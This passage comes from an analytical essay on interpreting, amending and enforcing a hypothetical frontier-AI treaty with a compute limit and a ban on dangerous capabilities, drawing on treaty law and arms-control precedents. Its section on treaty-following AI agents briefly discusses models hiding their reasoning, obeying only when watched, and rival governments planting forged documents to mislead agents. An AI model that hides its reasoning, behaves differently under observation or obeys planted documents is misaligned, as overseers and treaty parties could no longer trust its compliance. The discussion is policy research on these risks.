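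The forum's answer was deliberately ambiguous. Under its December 2019 draft, the requirement for a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a car uses an automated system that complies with national law and any applicable international technical rules. Governments that thought the change necessary could read this as a new rule, and the rest as confirming the old one. The amendment, now Article 34 bis, entered into force in July 2022. It applies only in the country whose rules the car meets.

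This worked because the parties could agree on a result without agreeing on the meaning. They also needed little from one another, since each country decides which cars may use its own roads. But people in other countries can use a model with dangerous capabilities as soon as one country allows a company to release it.

Governments are still working on fuller rules. The United Nations' timetable *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a meeting scheduled for December 2025 on a new legal instrument for automated vehicles in traffic. A different UN body, which sets technical standards for vehicles, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It will require manufacturers to demonstrate that their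 systems pose no unreasonable safety risk and to monitor them on the road.

This regulation falls under a separate 1958 agreement with a much quicker procedure. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July. They adopt it automatically unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and a state that objects is not bound. The six months do not include the time spent drafting. For a companion global regulation, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the intensive drafting alone took two years.

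### The delays beside a four-month doubling

Recent estimates suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. The table shows how many doublings would occur during each delay at that rate.

| What the parties had to do | Period | Delay | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: hold the next regular review | Planned interval | 5 years | 15 |
| Biological weapons: agree on another final declaration | 1996 to 2006 | 10 years | 30 |
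| Novichok: adopt the change after the attack | March 2018 to November 2019 | 21 months | 5 |
| Novichok: adopt the change after the first proposal | October 2018 to November 2019 | 13 months | 3 |
| Aerosols: vote on an understanding after the theatre siege | October 2002 to December 2021 | 19 years | 57 |
| Driver rule: get from first discussions to an amendment in force | 2001 to July 2022 | About 21 years | 62 |
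| Driver rule: get from draft text to an amendment in force | December 2019 to July 2022 | 31 months | 8 |
| Vehicle regulation: wait for objections | July 2026 to January 2027 | 6 months | 1.5 |

Fifteen doublings multiply a quantity by 32,768. If models could do one-hour tasks at one review, they would be able to do tasks that take about sixteen years of full-time work at the next. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and the number of doublings depends heavily on the rate. One of AISI's two estimates for cyber tasks would give about 13 doublings in five years, and the other only seven to eight.

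The longest delays in the table overstate how slow governments were. In 2001 no company had a driverless car to sell, and Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix only in October 2020, less than two years before the amendment took effect. Much of the delay also came before there was a text to vote on. Once governments had one, they took between nine months (for the aerosol decision, counting from the Council's recommendation) and 31 months.

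The OPCW does not yet have a text on AI for states to agree on. According to the *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the secretariat circulated two papers on AI, and thirteen national delegations and the EU spoke on emerging technologies. The conference took no decision under that item.

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of term. The ban on biological weapons covers new germs without a new declaration, so it keeps working between reviews. A number or a list stays the same until the parties change it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after 21 months, the time the Novichok change took, a run within a limit of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what would have taken about seven times as much compute at the start. A treaty with few parties would not necessarily be faster to change. The ABM Treaty talks about "strategic"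 missiles took four years.

Delay also favours whoever wants to deploy. Smith expects that once automated driving is common, its prevalence could become a strong argument that it is lawful. Companies could make the same argument under Clause B if governments let them release new models while the parties disputed the meaning of "dangerous capabilities". After a few years, governments that wanted a strict reading would have to explain why they had tolerated so many releases.

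On this record, the current-parties reading is quick enough to confirm a broad, purpose-based ban but too slow to keep a number or a list up to date without a special procedure. On the aerosol question, the parties still had not agreed after nineteen years. The record could improve a little if the parties adopt the new vehicle regulation in January 2027, but it would be more useful to see how quickly they revise it once a new kind of system causes a dispute.

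For a better record, the parties to a technology treaty would have to settle three or four disputed terms in a row, each within about eight months of the first solid evidence and without an attack to hurry them. The governments with most to lose would have to agree each time. The length of tasks that models can do doubles about every four months, so it would be about four times as long when the parties agreed as when the question arose. It would be a small start if the United States and China agreed that quickly on what counts as an "incident" for their new channel.

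## How far reinterpretation may go, and what happens when parties disagree

Suppose the three governments in the invented treaty do agree quickly. Training has become more efficient, so a run of 10^24 FLOP no longer looks safe, and within eight months they sign a statement that the limit in Clause A "means 10^23 FLOP". They call this an interpretation, so they don't ask their parliaments to vote on it. If the statement is really an amendment, they probably should ask for a vote.

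### Where interpretation ends

Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, annexed to a UN General Assembly resolution, an interpreter presumes that parties who agree on a treaty's meaning "intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend or to modify it". This gives governments a lot of room to reinterpret a treaty, because courts would rather stretch its words than find that the parties have changed it. For example, the 1944 convention on civil aviation appears to let charter flights land on the way to their destination without permission. States have long required permission anyway, and they now generally accept that the convention allows this.

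Practice sometimes goes beyond a treaty's words. Article 23 of the UN Charter still gives the Soviet Union a permanent seat on the Security Council, but Russia has occupied that seat since the Soviet Union broke up. Binder explains this by appealing to good faith and the Charter's purpose.

The presumption also protects the original bargain. A government cannot easily claim that years of lax conduct have repealed an obligation, because the conclusions add that the possibility of amending a treaty by practice "has not been generally recognized".

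The Commission once proposed a draft Article 38, which would have allowed the parties to modify a treaty through practice that established their agreement to modify it. Delegates at the Vienna conference in 1968 deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Some worried about conflicts with their constitutions, since officials could have changed a treaty through their conduct after a parliament had approved it. Many scholars think the delegates left the question to customary law, but international courts have mostly avoided saying that practice has modified a treaty.

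The European Court of Human Rights came closest to finding that states had informally amended a treaty in a 2010 case. The European Convention expressly allowed the death penalty, but by then all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances. The court took the signatures and the states' consistent practice as strong evidence that they had amended the Convention. The case is a poor precedent for informal amendment because nearly all of those states had also ratified the protocol.

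In *Treaty-text Loyalists' Burden with Subsequent State Practice*, Chigara (2021) argues that states' later practice should be able to modify treaties as well as interpret them. He regards consent as "elastic", in that states keep giving it as they apply a treaty. Negotiators often finish a text in haste. The conference that created the International Criminal Court began in June 1998 with about 1,400 disagreements marked in the draft and roughly a month to resolve them. Later practice can correct the resulting mistakes, while a formal amendment may be harder to achieve than the original treaty. He also cites the UN's intellectual property agency, where five governing bodies decided in 2000 to stop meeting or to dissolve themselves, without any amendment to the treaties that had set them up.

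His opponents care most about how states give their consent. Marcelo Kohen, whom Chigara quotes, writes that negotiation, parliamentary approval and ratification "cannot simply be replaced by an interpretation given to some activity on the ground". Dire Tladi warns of "amendment through interpretation" and of treaties that follow the "ever-changing moods of states". Bruno Simma, a former ICJ judge whom Chigara quotes with approval, replies that the parties' consent is decisive and that outsiders often cannot tell interpretation from amendment.

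Chigara is persuasive about gaps in a treaty and about its institutions. No government lost anything it had bargained for when those committees stopped meeting. A limit on training is different, because it may be exactly what a parliament approved. Binder observes that responsibility in the climate regime has shifted from legislatures to executives, because conferences of government representatives develop the obligations. Changing a training limit through reinterpretation would take that shift further.

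The statement about Clause A is therefore an amendment. "10^24" has one ordinary meaning, and neither the context nor the purpose of the treaty can make it mean 10^23. If the negotiators had agreed on 10^23 and somebody had mistyped it, Article 79 of the Vienna Convention would let the parties correct the error, but nobody mistyped it here. Practice would not lower the figure either. If all three regulators refused licences above 10^23 for ten years, they would still be complying with Clause A as written, since a state may always permit less than a treaty allows.

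The governments can still lower the limit with little formality. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets parties amend a treaty by agreement, and the agreement need not take the same form as the treaty. If the invented treaty has no amendment procedure, three signed letters could be enough under international law. Each country's constitution would determine whether its government needed approval before signing. The governments could also leave the treaty unchanged and make a political promise to license nothing above 10^23.

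Such a promise can only tighten the limit. Governments that wanted to allow runs of 10^25 FLOP would have to amend, leave, break or reinterpret the treaty.

### Which way reinterpretation runs

People who want treaties to keep up with technology usually expect updated readings to be stricter, and the well-known cases give them some support. The parties to the Paris Agreement moved towards 1.5°C, and judges found that greenhouse gases pollute the sea. But these examples come from courts and large conferences, and there is no judgment to study when a government loosens a rule for itself and nobody can sue.

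The Missile Technology Control Regime shows what can happen then. It is a voluntary arrangement that began in 1987, and its 35 members try to limit the spread of missiles and related technology that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres, and their export faces a "strong presumption" of denial.

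On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would reinterpret the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and treat certain Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which carries no presumption of denial. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) notes that American arms manufacturers had lobbied for years for easier exports of large drones. The policy resembled an American proposal of March 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules accordingly in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy.

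The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, with a policy of reviewing drone requests much as it reviews those for crewed fighter aircraft. This opened the way to selling more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact ease military drone exports* (2025). Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes the State Department's explanation to Congress that export controls "must keep pace with the speed and scope of technological developments", a rationale that advocates of stricter AI rules could also use.

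The 300-kilometre and 500-kilogram figures stayed the same, but the United States changed which drones they affected, first by adding a test of speed and then by comparing drones with fighter jets. A government could reinterpret Clause A in a similar way by deciding that a run no longer counts as a "training run" if the developer installs certain safeguards. The 10^24 figure would remain in the clause while larger runs went ahead.

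The American position has a reasonable defence. The members designed their rules around weapons of mass destruction, and a slow drone is not an obvious way to deliver a nuclear warhead. The United States also broke no treaty, because the regime is voluntary. The case still shows that a government that wants to make a sale can reinterpret a limit to allow it, and that a later administration from a different political party may leave the change in place. But a case from a voluntary regime cannot show how far a party to a binding AI treaty could go.

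### When the baseline moves

*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, says missiles and drones have gone from "weapons of ill repute to widely available weapons of choice". It treats the 2025 change as welcome but insufficient. Once many countries have large drones, a new sale seems to add less danger than it would have in 1987, and each sale makes them more common. With a shifting baseline like this, people judge each change against the latest situation, so they can miss how much has changed in total.

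"Dangerous" in Clause B could weaken in the same way. Suppose a novice using only what is freely available has a 5% chance of producing a workable plan for making a pathogen, and the parties agree that a model is dangerous if it raises this chance by at least 10 percentage points. A company may then lawfully release a model that raises it to 14%. If anyone can download that model, 14% becomes the new baseline, and the next model may raise the chance to 23%. After five releases of this size the chance is 50%, and no company has broken the rule. If the parties had fixed the baseline at its January 2025 level of 5%, the treaty would have banned any model that raised the chance to 15% or more, including the second one.

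The government that wants to allow the fifth model can fairly say that banning it would not take the first four off the internet. The same is true of every release, which is why the rule fails. An interpreter could reasonably treat help that became available through a leak outside the treaty differently from help that came from models the parties had licensed themselves. The parties could not have prevented the leak by obeying Clause B, whereas counting help from their own models would mean that each permitted release made the next, more capable one legal. But Clause B doesn't draw this distinction, and a government under pressure from its companies may not want to.

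The evidence so far is too thin to show that reinterpretation generally loosens limits. The American changes of 2020 and 2025 loosened them, as did the broad reading of the missile defence treaty in 1985. But if each reinterpretation had been equally likely to loosen or tighten a limit, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three would loosen one. All three also came from the United States, and two concerned the same arrangement.

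A better test would start by choosing a list of arms control and technology agreements before looking at how governments had reinterpreted them. Researchers would collect every change in an official reading, including legal opinions and licensing policies that never reached a court. People who did not know which government had made a change would judge whether the new reading allowed more or less than the old one. Researchers would then compare changes made by one government with those made jointly, and record whether that government's own industry was ahead in the technology.

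If self-interest drives reinterpretation, we would expect governments to loosen limits where their industry leads and favour strict readings where it lags. This theory would be doubtful if governments acting alone tightened limits about as often as they loosened them, or if other parties usually got the looser readings reversed. A count of announced reinterpretations would still somewhat understate tightening, because a government that decides to do more than a treaty requires need not announce a new interpretation.

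### Two states agree and one objects

Zarbiyev (2024) quotes the jurist Lassa Oppenheim's view that if the parties choose an interpretation, "no other has any basis". Oppenheim thought other interpretations could be considered only when the parties disagree. The parties to the invented treaty now disagree, and no court has jurisdiction. The table shows the outcome under each reading of three disputes in which two governments want a change and the third objects.

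| Reading | Two want Clause B to cover cyberattack | Two want to allow a second bioweapons model because the first is freely available | Two want Clause A's limit to be 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intent | Probably covered, if the drafters meant a general rule about severe harm | Probably still banned, because the clause bans models "with" the capability | Limit stays at 10^24 |
| Current parties | No agreement, so the interpreter returns to the text and purpose | No agreement, so the interpreter returns to the text and purpose | Limit stays at 10^24 |
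| Evolutionary interpretation | Covered | Still banned for now, unless the accepted meaning of "dangerous" narrows | Limit stays at 10^24 |

The objector has the weaker legal case on cyberattack and the stronger one on the other two disputes. Without a court, though, a stronger case may change little. Under Clause B, once one government allows a model's release, people in the other countries can use it too, so the most permissive government largely determines which models are available everywhere, even when its reading is wrong. The objector does better under Clause A, because it can keep licensing runs between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

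Delay in objecting can weaken a government's legal position. Suppose all three governments tolerate models that can attack networks for two years, and then two of them object. Their earlier conduct suggests that Clause B does not cover these models, while an evolving meaning of "dangerous" suggests that it does. Arato (2011), in *Subsequent Practice and Evolutive Interpretation*, points out that interpreting a treaty by the parties' practice and by evolving meaning can exclude each other, and asks which, if either, an interpreter should use when the evidence is uncertain. Here the evolving meaning seems safer, because two years of inaction might only mean that the governments were still testing the models. If they had formally licensed the models as lawful under Clause B, their practice would count for much more.

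The two governments that want cyberattack covered can also put pressure on the third, for example by refusing to sell it chips if no other treaty forbids that. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention also allows parties to suspend a treaty in response to a material breach. One of its provisions suits arms control because it lets any party except the one in breach suspend its own obligations when the breach radically changes every party's position. But if the two governments suspended the treaty and Clause B did not cover cyberattack, they would be in breach themselves.

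### Leaving the treaty

A government that cannot accept the others' reading can withdraw if the treaty allows it. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The government must also give at least twelve months' notice. If the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold during those twelve months.

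Threatening to leave the treaty mostly helps the side that wants a looser reading. A government that wants to deploy more models would gain that freedom by withdrawing, although it would also release the others from their promises to it. A government that wants stricter limits would lose the existing ones if it withdrew. In a deadlock over Clause B, the two stricter governments might therefore give way to keep the third in the treaty.

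The other possible exit is a fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. A state can rely on it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

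A state that caused the change by breaching the treaty cannot use the article, and no state can use it to get out of a treaty that sets a boundary.

Hungary tried this argument in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty. Before the ICJ, it cited the end of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The court held in 1997 that these changes, even taken together, did not radically transform the remaining obligations. It did not consider the environmental developments completely unforeseen, and it noted that the treaty's clauses would have allowed the parties to take account of them. The judges said that Article 62 applies only in exceptional cases.

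Advances in AI would rarely meet this standard. A government could hardly call rapid progress in AI unforeseen, and more efficient training makes Clause A less burdensome. Article 62 concerns what a state still has to do, and that would stay the same even if the limit no longer protected the state from its rivals. A government would have its strongest case if a development that nobody had considered at the signing made compliance far more burdensome. A review clause would weaken even that argument, since it would suggest that the parties had expected surprises and chosen another way to deal with them.

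The judges found that both sides had broken the Danube treaty, Hungary by abandoning the work and Czechoslovakia by diverting the river. They left the treaty in force and told Hungary and Slovakia to find "an agreed solution within the cooperative context of the Treaty". According to Binder, the two countries had still not found a solution more than 25 years later, and the case was still pending. If three governments disagreed over an AI treaty and had no court to hear the dispute, they would have to start that negotiation themselves.

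## Drafting the answer into the treaty

The three governments would have less to negotiate if the drafters had already chosen how to read the treaty. States can agree on their own rules of interpretation in place of the Vienna rules, so drafters can write one of the three readings into the text. They can also decide who settles disputes about meaning and what applies in the meantime.

### Fixing or freeing a term

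The drafters could fix the meaning of Clause B by adding that "dangerous capabilities" means what the parties' AI regulators understood by the phrase on the day of signature. To let the meaning change over time, they could instead add that the phrase has whatever meaning is current when a party applies the treaty. An interpreter would have to follow either sentence, because Article 31(4) requires a term to be given a special meaning if the parties intended it.

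If the meaning is fixed, an official in 2030 has to find out how regulators used the phrase in January 2025. The drafters could help by annexing the test reports and policy papers they relied on. But a capability that none of those documents mentions would then probably fall outside the ban, however dangerous it turned out to be.

If the meaning of a treaty term is free to change, the treaty needs a source for current usage, or companies may end up supplying it. The drafters could provide that a capability counts as dangerous once the laws of two of the three parties list it. Clause B would then cover cyberattack as soon as two legislatures had listed it. But any two parties could also widen the third's obligations by passing laws at home.

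Drafters can also let a term's coverage expand but not shrink. Suppose new capabilities can enter Clause B, but none leaves it merely because models with that capability are freely available. The second bioweapons model would stay banned. But if a good vaccine later made help with a particular pathogen harmless, the parties would need an amendment to lift the ban on that help.

Clause A is easier to draft as a fixed threshold than as one that adjusts for training efficiency. Anyone can apply "10^24 FLOP, however efficient training becomes". Adding "or the equivalent at the efficiency of January 2025" would require an agreed way to measure efficiency. The drafters could name a laboratory and a set of tests to produce an official figure, but then the parties would argue about the tests.

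All of this assumes that the negotiators can agree. Making them choose between a fixed and a changing meaning could cost them the treaty.

### Recording the purpose

A statement of purpose helps with cases the drafters didn't foresee. If the invented treaty's stated aim were to prevent severe harm of any kind from AI, a government could hardly argue that Clause B covers only biological and chemical weapons. A government that wanted that limit would have to insist on a narrower preamble.

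The MIRI draft's purpose is about as broad as possible. In its preamble, the parties are "alarmed" by the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone. Article I then forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, on the ground that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. An interpreter who took this purpose seriously would resolve most doubts against the developer, even for models that few people consider close to superintelligence.

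Governments may find it harder to agree on a purpose than on a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that signatories could want to slow AI because of rogue systems, engineered pandemics, military instability or unemployment. They could all sign the same FLOP limit for different reasons. If the preamble listed every reason, it would support almost any interpretation of the treaty, so a purpose clause is useful only if negotiators leave some purposes out.

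### Faster procedures for numbers and lists

Drafters can put numbers, lists and test methods in a technical annex that the parties can amend more quickly than the main text, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists. But it is hard to decide what counts as technical. Lowering a limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP changes one digit, but it could end a company's main project. An annex should therefore specify which entries the quick procedure may change, and by how much.

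The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting a majority bind a party that votes against a change. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer had committed governments mainly to research, and two years later the Protocol added binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" those limits. They must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries under the Protocol's special terms and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notification, without ratification.

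The parties have used this power to move quickly. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They made these adjustments by consensus, so the record doesn't show how a powerful government would react to being outvoted. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, while a company that wants a larger training run may have nothing comparable to turn to.

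An adjustment can only change the limits on chemicals that the Protocol already controls. To add a chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A similar procedure would therefore suit Clause A much better than Clause B. Two of the three governments would make up the necessary two-thirds, so they could impose a limit of 10^23 FLOP on the third. None of the three readings gave them that power. If training efficiency triples each year, a permitted run would be about 1.7 times as efficient by the end of the six-month wait.

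The United States and China would be very unlikely to agree to let other states outvote them on a limit on their own companies. If the drafters required every majority to include both, each would have a veto. The drafters might instead let a majority tighten the limit but require consensus to loosen it, which would appeal most to governments that don't expect to lead in AI.

### Bodies that interpret

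Under Article 23 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Conference of the Parties may consider questions of interpretation and make "specific recommendations" on them. It may also help parties settle a dispute amicably, but it cannot impose an answer. The convention leaves the voting rule to the Conference's rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus.

A recommendation could still count as a subsequent agreement, but only if every party supported it. The convention therefore adopts a version of the current-parties reading and adds a regular meeting where the parties can agree. That may be enough for broad principles, since questions about them are seldom urgent, but it would not keep a FLOP limit up to date.

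The MIRI draft gives more power to a Research Controls division, on which every party has a representative. The division may "interpret and clarify" the restrictions on AI research and may also modify them, so it seldom has to decide where interpretation ends. But the draft requires the leading powers to review modifications and doesn't clearly require them to review clarifications, so the division would have a reason to call a change a clarification.

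### When Washington or Beijing refuses

Scher and colleagues assign that review to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. That body's Director-General proposes changes to the FLOP limits. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

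Suppose better training methods make runs of 10^24 FLOP look dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the limit to 10^23. If the United States approves the change but China does not, the lower limit lapses without China having to veto it. Suppose instead that the Director-General wants to raise the limit to 10^25. The emergency power hardly applies, since waiting to raise a limit is seldom a security risk, although a government might claim to need a larger model for defence.

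| | Lowering the limit to 10^23 FLOP | Raising the limit to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| In the first thirty days | The lower limit applies, if delay is a security risk | The limit normally stays at 10^24 |
| After one member refuses | The limit returns to 10^24 | The limit stays at 10^24 |
| What the other member can still do alone | Have its inspectors refuse individual runs | Nothing, because the refusing member can also veto exemptions |

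Either refusal keeps the written limit in place, but 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a better model every year, so a government that blocks a lower limit gets a gradual loosening without having to ask for one. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes the agreement resilient to pressure to relax its limits. The rule does prevent a decision to relax them, but it also lets a single government block the reductions needed to keep them from weakening.

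The inspectors could partly make up for this. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility. Either may refuse, and the draft does not list the permissible grounds. If China blocked the lower limit, American inspectors could still refuse every run between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, including those in China. In practice, one government could tighten the limit by itself but not loosen it. China could retaliate by refusing American runs, and these refusals might stop research that the agreement was meant to allow.

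The thirty-day rule is also unclear on two points. A member might try to veto an emergency change on the third day. The general veto and the commentary attached by Scher and colleagues support this, but under the clause such changes "remain in effect for thirty days". Nothing in the text prevents the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. An objecting member could not dismiss the Director-General on its own, because the Council acts by consensus. The drafters could settle each point in one sentence.

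### An expiry date

Drafters can also make the treaty end on a fixed date, so that the parties have to renegotiate its terms or lose it. This can prompt governments to negotiate, but doesn't guarantee that they will agree. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, ran for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The two governments extended it, but Russia suspended its participation during the extension, and the treaty has since expired.

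Finke asks when an agreement that caps training compute should relax its limits. The study, from July 2026, assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed and that some other states could still develop frontier AI. It judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here in the order of importance that Finke suggests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects whether AI has really become safer to develop, even if companies try to game it.
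- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments keep a plausible way out if their assessment changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

The table shows Finke's grades for six types of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
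| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in preparedness has the best grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In Finke's example, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system designed to refuse harmful requests, and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had relaxed its limits after the first result, the parties would have learned of their mistake within a week.

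Finke also surveyed older treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specifies achievements that would end the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a state may leave while the problem remains. An AI agreement with a substantive test for ending its limits would therefore be new.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke would leave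 out the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could catch up.

This plan postpones the dispute over what "safe enough" means until the parties know more. Its weakness is that the agreement ends unless they extend it or accept new conditions, so a government that wants to escape the limits can do so by refusing both. The MIRI draft has no end date, so a refusal leaves its limits in place. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the move to the next phase. This would reduce the problem but bring back the question of who can be outvoted.

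An expiry date has other drawbacks. Finke expects developers to prepare for expiry if they think the parties won't renew, and lobbying to concentrate on the renewal decision. Five years is also a long time to leave the limit unadjusted. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run at the limit at the end of that period would be equivalent to one 243 times as large at the beginning.

### AI agents that obey a treaty

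Governments might also build compliance into their AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that states deploy agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow instructions except where an action would violate a designated treaty. An agent built to serve its government but not to follow the law might break a treaty without being told to, and other governments could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation. If states could verify that each other's agents comply with the treaty, they might need fewer intrusive inspections.

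The proposal is mainly about agents that governments use, but companies do most frontier development. A treaty could require each state to impose the same design on its companies. The agents would still have to work out what the treaty means. The article suggests that they could apply the Vienna rules to a fairly conventional treaty, or that the drafters could write special rules of interpretation and set up arbitral or judicial bodies to support those rules.

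Under the first route in Clause B, a ministry might tell its agent to deploy a model that can break into computer networks. The agent would start with the ordinary meaning of "dangerous capabilities". A language model learns usage from its training data, so an agent retrained every year would tend to apply that year's meaning. The government would then be using evolutionary interpretation without having chosen it, unless the drafters had specified which date's meaning applies.

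The agent also has to consider the treaty's purpose. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends stating it clearly, because an agent that sees only a list of restrictions may find a way around them. The agent must then check for later agreements. If the three governments signed a statement on cyberattack this morning, an agent still using yesterday's file could act unlawfully.

Evidence of later practice is easier to manipulate. A government that wanted a looser reading could plant a forged communiqué where its rivals' agents would find it. It could also publish hundreds of genuine licensing decisions that cite its own interpretation. The agent would have to check whether the other parties had accepted the practice, and whether a government's silence counted as acceptance, rather than count documents.

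The second route allows a simpler defence against forged agreements. The drafters could tell agents to rely only on agreements in a digitally signed register, kept by the treaty's depositary. This would exclude most forgeries, but it would also exclude tacit agreement. For example, the Security Council's practice on abstentions, which the ICJ accepted in 1971, developed through conduct, and no state would have registered it at the start.

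*Treaty-Following AI* finds nothing in the Vienna Convention that disqualifies a machine from interpreting a treaty. It treats an AI agent's reading as an internal check that binds nobody else. It also suggests that agents could handle much longer treaties, with separate rules for individual data centres and conditional rules for future technology. It concedes, though, that longer texts can contain more ambiguities and contradictions.

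The article raises serious doubts about whether the agents would be reliable. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Training on human approval can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, which is a particular danger in legal argument. When developers penalise bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. Human lawyers may also stop noticing the agents' mistakes as the agents become better at law. The article describes today's agents as too brittle for the proposal, which is meant for more capable future systems.

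It offers a pragmatic fallback, in which governments test an agent until they all accept its conclusions, even if they can't verify how it reached them. That could work for familiar cases, but treaty disputes about new technology mostly involve cases nobody thought to test. An agent might also obey the treaty only when it is being watched.

It is also unclear whether a state is responsible when its AI agent breaks a treaty by itself. The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility requires "some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* favours an evolutionary reading of the Commission's articles that would attribute the agent's conduct to the state. The drafters could avoid relying on that reading by stating in the treaty that the agent's conduct is attributed to the state, as the paper also suggests.

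If AI agents' conduct counts as the state's, it might also count as state practice. The article suggests this could help stabilise a treaty's meaning. But thousands of copies of one model would repeat the same mistake, which would look like consistent practice from outside. Drafters could prevent this by providing that an agent's conduct is not evidence of what the parties have agreed unless a government confirms it.

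### Does delegation hide new obligations?

A parliament that approved a limit of 10^24 FLOP might later find its country bound by 10^22 because a council or a technical body had changed the number. Its members could complain that they never consented to the stricter obligation, just as they could if an amendment were disguised as interpretation.

The usual justification for binding states to later changes in a treaty is that they consented to the procedure for making them. This is a good justification when the treaty limits what the procedure can do, because legislators can then consider the worst case before they vote. They can't do this with the MIRI draft, which sets no upper or lower bound on changes to the FLOP limits. The draft also lets the Council amend the articles themselves, and amendments take effect once the Council's members agree. With the initial membership, two governments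 could amend the treaty for every other party.

The other parties would receive an explanation of each amendment. They could suggest their own and attend a review conference every three years. A state that disagreed could leave, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and then hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as a way to keep the agreement flexible. But the objection succeeds for the states outside it, because they would have agreed in advance to almost anything that the United States and China later decided.

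The two leading powers could also face the objection at home. After the ABM Treaty dispute, the Senate insisted that a president may not agree to a new interpretation without going back to Congress. Senators would probably ask whether their original consent covered an American vote on the Council to change a limit, and they could require the treaty to define how much such a vote may change.

As a compromise, legislatures could approve a range. For example, they might let the technical body set the limit anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and require a new vote for anything outside it. If the body started at the top and lowered the limit to match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it would reach the bottom in just over two years, or in about fifteen months if the gain were sixfold. A wider range would last longer, but legislators would be consenting to a less certain obligation.

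Obligations can also be hidden in how a body or an agent interprets its instructions. The treaty could require both to publish every disputed interpretation and the reasons for it. It could also make an interpretation lapse unless the parties confirm it within a set time. Publication would let parliaments see what their governments had accepted. But it would also show developers exactly what they could do without breaching the treaty, and some of the reasons might reveal how to build a banned capability. The parties would therefore sometimes have to give legislators the details in confidence.
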